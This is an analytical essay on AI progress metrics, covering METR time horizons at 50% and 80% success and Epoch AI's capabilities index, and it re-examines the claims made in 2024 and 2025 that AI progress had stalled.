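The evidence on the level of horizons consists of ratios at 80% success. Besides the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between horizons converted from Epoch AI's index and internal ones for the same models, Naam reports that the figures in the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, and this implies internal horizons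 of about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

Critics have raised three objections, which Naam lists in an addendum. One is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong starting point. Ho and colleagues originally used an exponential formula to convert a capability C into a horizon of exp(3.69 × C - 4.58). An error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by a factor of 1.45, and an error of 0.5 changes it more than sixfold. For the strongest models, the formula also extrapolates well past the longest tasks METR had used.

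Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam's largest ratios compare the best model from any company with agents at OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5 held the record on Epoch AI's index in the summer. Such a lead could explain much of the difference between the ratios of 33 and 133, but not the ratio of 33 itself, which compares like with like.

The third is that some real tasks are impossible, because the idea was bad or the instructions left out something essential. This affects the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model needs 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.46, that alone makes the 80% horizon about eight times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon.

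Even a correct ratio of 33 would be less surprising than it sounds, because horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, as METR (2026) noted in January. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on making coffee in the real world.

The claim about pace matters more here, because a constant gap of any size would leave the doubling time unchanged. OpenAI's two bands allow a rough check. Take the middle of each band as its task length, and draw METR's kind of curve through the two success rates:

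| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, progress looks very slow, as Naam found. At 50%, it is only somewhat slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months from its new suite. The two horizons diverge because success rose more on longer tasks, which made the curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. The 80% figures are extrapolations far outside the bands, so they deserve little weight on their own, though they are close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio.

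Two readings fit these numbers. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, perhaps because those are impossible or need a person to answer a question. Or researchers may have started delegating a different kind of long task. On the first reading, users who need reliability have seen little progress, while those who can check and retry have seen a lot. Neither reading amounts to a general slowdown, and we can't tell which is right from Naam's data without success rates for a fixed set of tasks.

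METR's latest results support Naam's view of the models' current level of ability. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' performance on METR's costlier tasks was closer to OpenAI's internal figures, as one would expect if cheap, easily marked tasks overstate what models can do. To find out whether the gap is also widening, METR would have to test several more generations of models on the same costlier tasks.

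## Past claims that AI progress had stalled, re-examined

Between April 2024 and August 2025, critics and journalists claimed three times that AI progress was slowing or about to stall. Enough time has passed to examine how much room for improvement was left on the measures behind each claim, what harder tests showed in the same months, and what happened over the following year.

GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks published in 2018, is the best-known early case of models reaching the top of a test's scale. They passed its human baseline in 2019, about a year after its release, and its designers replaced it with SuperGLUE, a harder set that didn't last much longer. The top GLUE scores could hardly rise any further, so a careless reader could have mistaken the flat scores for a stall. But researchers mostly concluded that the test had become too easy, and no one prominent seems to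 have claimed because of it that progress had stopped.

### April 2024: MMLU and a word puzzle

In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus (2024) replied to Ethan Mollick's claim that language models' capabilities double every 5 to 14 months. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a longtime critic of language models, pointed out that the study behind the claim had measured the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, which had halved about every eight months. Like the price of a fixed score, that figure can keep falling whether or not the best models improve.

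Marcus then plotted the MMLU scores of successive GPT models, which Lee gives as 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo, released 13 months after GPT-4, scored about the same, and Marcus took this as tentative evidence of diminishing returns.

Marcus himself wrote that the practical ceiling might be 95%, but his gut feeling was that models hadn't reached it. His 95% estimate was close, since faulty questions limit scores to about 93.5%. But he underestimated how much a ceiling can slow the rise in scores before models reach it.

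From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the score rose 42.5 points in 34 months. At that rate, a model released 14 months after GPT-4 would have scored 104%. If the score had instead kept its earlier pace in logits, measured against a ceiling of 93.5%, it would have reached 91%. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 88.7%. The ceiling therefore explains about 13 of the 15 points by which GPT-4o fell short of the linear projection. It does not explain the other two, and GPT-4o's gain in logits was only about two-fifths of what the earlier pace implied. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because differences in how testers prompt models can easily change a score by a point or two.

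Marcus also looked for a test on which models were still far from the ceiling, and chose Connections, a word-grouping puzzle in *The New York Times*. He estimated that bright people score 90% or more, and no model was close to that. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did only modestly better than GPT-4. One puzzle is a narrow test, but a ceiling can't explain the small gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

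The Epoch Capabilities Index, which didn't exist when he made the claim, suggests he was right about the preceding year. The highest score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 127.6 for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, a gain of 1.4 points in 13 months. The 90% intervals for the two models overlap almost completely, so the real gain could have been several points or nothing. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* sees the same lull in time horizons at 80% success, which look stagnant after GPT-4 and then rise quickly.

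Marcus's forecast was much less accurate than his description of the past. He suggested that the wall he had warned about in 2022 "may finally be approaching". Over the next 12 months, the record on Epoch AI's index rose 19.5 points, to 147.1 for o3. The lull may already have ended when he wrote. According to a comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a fit with a single bend puts the start of the faster growth in time horizons at February or March 2024, although Epoch AI dates it to October.

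### November 2024: OpenAI's Orion

That autumn, the doubts came from inside the industry. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, published by the technology news site The Information, reported on OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it wasn't consistently better at programming. eWeek's *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* (2024) attributes this judgement to employees who had used and tested the model. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus declared that his April diagnosis had been right and cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that adding more chips was no longer making models more intelligent.

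Saturation may not explain this episode, even though leading models were then bunched near 90% on MMLU. The people who said in November that progress had hit a wall relied mainly on unpublished results and staff impressions. They also gave a cause, which was that pretraining larger models on more text no longer brought the gains it once had. Outsiders couldn't check how much room for improvement OpenAI's internal tests left.

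Returns to scale had always been diminishing. In a comment quoted in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), the writer Gwern explained that developers had measured the effect extensively and used the resulting formulas to plan their models. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern defines a real slowdown as a result worse than those formulas predict.

On that definition, the Orion reports can't settle the question. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing removes a fifth of a model's avoidable error, that GPT-4 used 100 times as much computing as GPT-3, and that Orion used ten times as much as GPT-4. The avoidable error would fall from 1.00 to 0.64 and then to 0.51, so Orion's gain would be about a third of GPT-4's even though the relationship between computing and error hadn't changed. To detect a real slowdown, an analyst would need to know both how much computing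 Orion used and its avoidable error, and OpenAI had published neither.

The released models suggest that increasing size alone was producing smaller gains. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index. In the same month, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's line of small, fast models, scored 135.8. In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport adds that Grok 3 did not clearly beat its competitors, although xAI pretrained it on 100,000 chips, reportedly with many times the computing used for GPT-4. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also finds a slowdown or plateau after GPT-4 in the time horizons of models without reasoning training.

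The slowdown in pretraining was therefore probably partly real, at least at some companies, but its cause is less clear. If gw's unconfirmed account of OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining is right, the cause was an engineering problem at one company, and the formulas may have been sound.

The wider claim, that AI progress as a whole had stalled, was wrong when Marcus made it. The first reasoning models had appeared in September 2024, and o1 raised the record on Epoch AI's index from 136.6 to 142.7 in December, within weeks of the Orion reports. Progress had also sped up among models without built-in reasoning, whose record rose 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025, compared with 1.4 points in the 13 months before. Smaller models improved too, so much of the gain probably came from better data and training methods.

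### August 2025: the reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations very high. Within weeks, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that many users saw only an incremental improvement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the mood to that just before the AI winter of the 1980s, when investors abandoned the field. Yann LeCun of Meta saw diminishing returns for language models trained on text alone, but no ceiling for systems that learn from video. According to the article, the doubts were already starting to affect American trade and technology policy.

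Several commentators inferred a slowdown from benchmark scores. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* reported that models' gains on benchmarks appeared to be slowing. *New Scientist* compared GPT-5's gains with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025), a rebuttal in the AI newsletter Obsolete, gives two examples that the magazine's reporter supplied on request. The MMLU score had risen from 44% to 86% with GPT-4, but only a few points more with GPT-5. On HumanEval, GPT-3 had solved none of the 164 short programming problems, GPT-4 had solved 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

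Neither MMLU nor HumanEval could have measured a second leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because GPT-4 had left about seven attainable points on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval. GPT-3 had scored zero on HumanEval, so a floor effect also hides the true size of the earlier leap on that test. By 2025, HumanEval no longer ranked strong models reliably. Epoch AI notes that o4-mini, a weaker model than GPT-5 on its index, had already scored 99%.

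Progress looked very different on tests with more room for improvement. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in late 2023, and Obsolete puts GPT-5 at 65%. OpenAI's *ડેવલપર્સ માટે GPT‑5 રજૂ કરીએ છીએ* (2025), the Gujarati version of its launch announcement, gives 74.9%, presumably with a different set-up. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in May 2024 and GPT-5 Pro nearly 97%.

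Time horizons grew slightly faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The newsletter Obsolete conceded a relative slowdown because GPT-5's time horizon was about 27 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's was about 33 times GPT-3's. But GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came only 29 months after GPT-4. The time horizon therefore doubled every 6.7 months in the first step and every 6.1 months in the second.

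#### Falling behind rivals

Critics also pointed out that GPT-5 did not beat its competitors. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton found that it performed in the middle tier across a range of tasks, though it was cheap and fast. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 9.9%, compared with 16% for xAI's Grok 4, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025). Both scores were at least 84 points below the maximum, so this result was not due to a benchmark ceiling.

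Comparing GPT-5 with rivals such as Grok 4, then only a month old, measures how far OpenAI led other companies, not how fast the frontier was moving. If five companies improve at the same rapid pace, none of their new models will look impressive beside the other four. GPT-5 scored 150, almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models from several companies, which stood at 150.1 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.

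OpenAI had also released most of the improvement in stages. GPT-5 scored 23.8 index points above GPT-4, but o1 was already 16.5 points above GPT-4 by December 2024, and o3 was 20.9 points above it by April 2025. People who had followed every release therefore saw a gain of less than three points in August, rather than the 23.8 seen by people who had last used GPT-4. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, counts o1 and o3 among the models that did shock people.

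Everyday use can also hit a ceiling. Altman told reporters that the underlying models were still improving rapidly but that chatbots were "not going to get much better". If GPT-4o already handled a person's usual requests well, such as recipes and polite emails, GPT-5 has little room to improve on them. Obsolete similarly argues that reasoning models had made their largest gains in mathematics and programming, where most users couldn't judge them.

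#### The argument from training methods

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had a stronger argument that did not depend on flat scores. He accepted that GPT-5 did better on programming tests, but thought the gains were narrow. He compared AI companies to carmakers that had stopped building better cars and were tuning the ones they had, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning refine a pretrained model without replacing it.

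Epoch AI found that progress sped up in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML, which gives some support to the claim about narrowness. However, the records on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which test unfamiliar puzzles and games, passed 90% within 13 months of GPT-5's release.

Newport's timing was further off. On NPR's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), he said progress had become much flatter some time after GPT-4 and that the industry had first noticed this in late 2023 or early 2024. That fits the flat year on Epoch AI's index. But by August 2025 the index had risen more than 22 points since the end of that year, so he was describing an old lull as the current state of the field. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) suggests that AI's ability to work autonomously may have been advancing faster than the long-term trend.

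### The year before and the year after

The table uses Epoch AI's data to compare the three episodes on one scale. It gives the highest score on the index up to the end of the month in which each claim appeared, and the gains over the 12 months before and after.

| Claim | Record at the time | Gain in the previous 12 months | Gain in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (Marcus on MMLU) | 127.6 | 1.4 | 19.5 |
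| November 2024 (Orion) | 136.6 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 150.0 | 20.0 | 12.5 |

None of the claims preceded a stall, but the last row gives the optimists less support than the other two. The index rose less in the year after GPT-5 than in the year before it, so a forecast of slower progress made in August 2025 would have been right about the index.

Part of the reason is that the earlier year included the one-time jump from reasoning models. A gain of 12.5 points is also twice the yearly pace of models without reasoning. The choice of dates matters too, because Epoch AI took its data on 1 September 2026, a day before GPT-6 came out. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1*, a page that uses later data, lists a record of 173. GPT-5.1 led the index on its release in November 2025 and now ranks 70th. The index changed slightly between the two datasets, so the 173 isn't exactly comparable, but the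 change is far too small to explain the difference.

### Slower than before, or slower than expected?

Some of the most careful pessimism in August 2025 concerned forecasts of AI progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. By this measure, progress in 2025 was around 50% faster than the historical rate.

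Greenblatt was nevertheless disappointed. Developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, and he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short, or about eight months of progress at the 2025 rate. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

He also warned that the faster pace might be a one-time bump from o3, with growth since then closer to the historical average. He expected doublings about every 170 days over the next two years, which turned out too cautious. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, and even the upper end of its interval is about 150 days. The new suite contains different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact.

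tdko (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, made a similar argument against the AI 2027 scenario. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and one of the scenario's curves required about four hours by the end of 2025. An author of the forecast agreed that progress looked slower than AI 2027 had projected, but replied that the curve was a simplified version of the original model, which GPT-5 did not strongly contradict. On the published curve, tdko was right. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

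AI progress can speed up and still fall short of a forecast, as it did in 2025, or slow down and still beat a forecast that was too low. Falling short of a forecast is therefore evidence about the forecaster's model rather than about whether progress has slowed, but headlines about GPT-5 often treated the two as the same. Likewise, Cotra found early in 2026 that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked too conservative, but this alone doesn't establish that progress had accelerated since January.

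After Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly behind GPT-5 in autumn 2025, another participant in tdko's thread expected the exponential growth in task length to level off soon, but allowed that one data point might be misleading. About four months later, METR measured Opus 4.6's task length at roughly 12 hours. That estimate has a wide interval, but its lower end, about 5 hours, is more than twice GPT-5's original figure.

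### How often a ceiling was to blame

| Evidence for a stall | Room for improvement | Does a ceiling explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, April 2024 | About 7 points above GPT-4 | Mostly |
| Connections, April 2024 | Large | No |
| Orion, November 2024 | Unknown, since the tests were private | Nothing suggests it |
| MMLU, August 2025 | About 7 points above GPT-4 | Yes |
| HumanEval, August 2025 | 33 points above GPT-4 | Largely |
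| ARC-AGI-2, August 2025 | 84 points above Grok 4 | No |

A ceiling explains three of these six pieces of evidence, all of them from two old tests. Answering every claim of a stall with "the benchmark is saturated" would have been right that progress would continue in all three episodes, but it would have misexplained half of the evidence. The other three pieces misled for different reasons. Marcus had found a real lull and expected it to continue. The Orion reports concerned one way of improving models when another was about to succeed. The ARC-AGI-2 comparison was between companies.

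These three episodes can't show that claims of a stall are usually false, because they are famous partly for how visibly models improved afterwards. If critics had made 20 such claims, a writer who picked the three most embarrassing would find all three wrong whether five or 15 of the 20 had turned out to be right. The episodes are also far from independent, since they fall within 17 months, concern the same few companies and all involve Marcus.

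Some lulls were real, such as the slow years on the first version of ARC-AGI before 2024. A claim in 2023 that larger language models were making little progress on its puzzles would have remained correct for another year.

Estimating how often stall claims hold up would require a list of claims recorded as people make them, with the measure, the deadline and the result that would count as a stall fixed in advance. Marcus's April article comes close to supplying one entry. He named Connections as a test with room for improvement, and his claim would have held up if the best scores on that puzzle had barely changed by April 2025.
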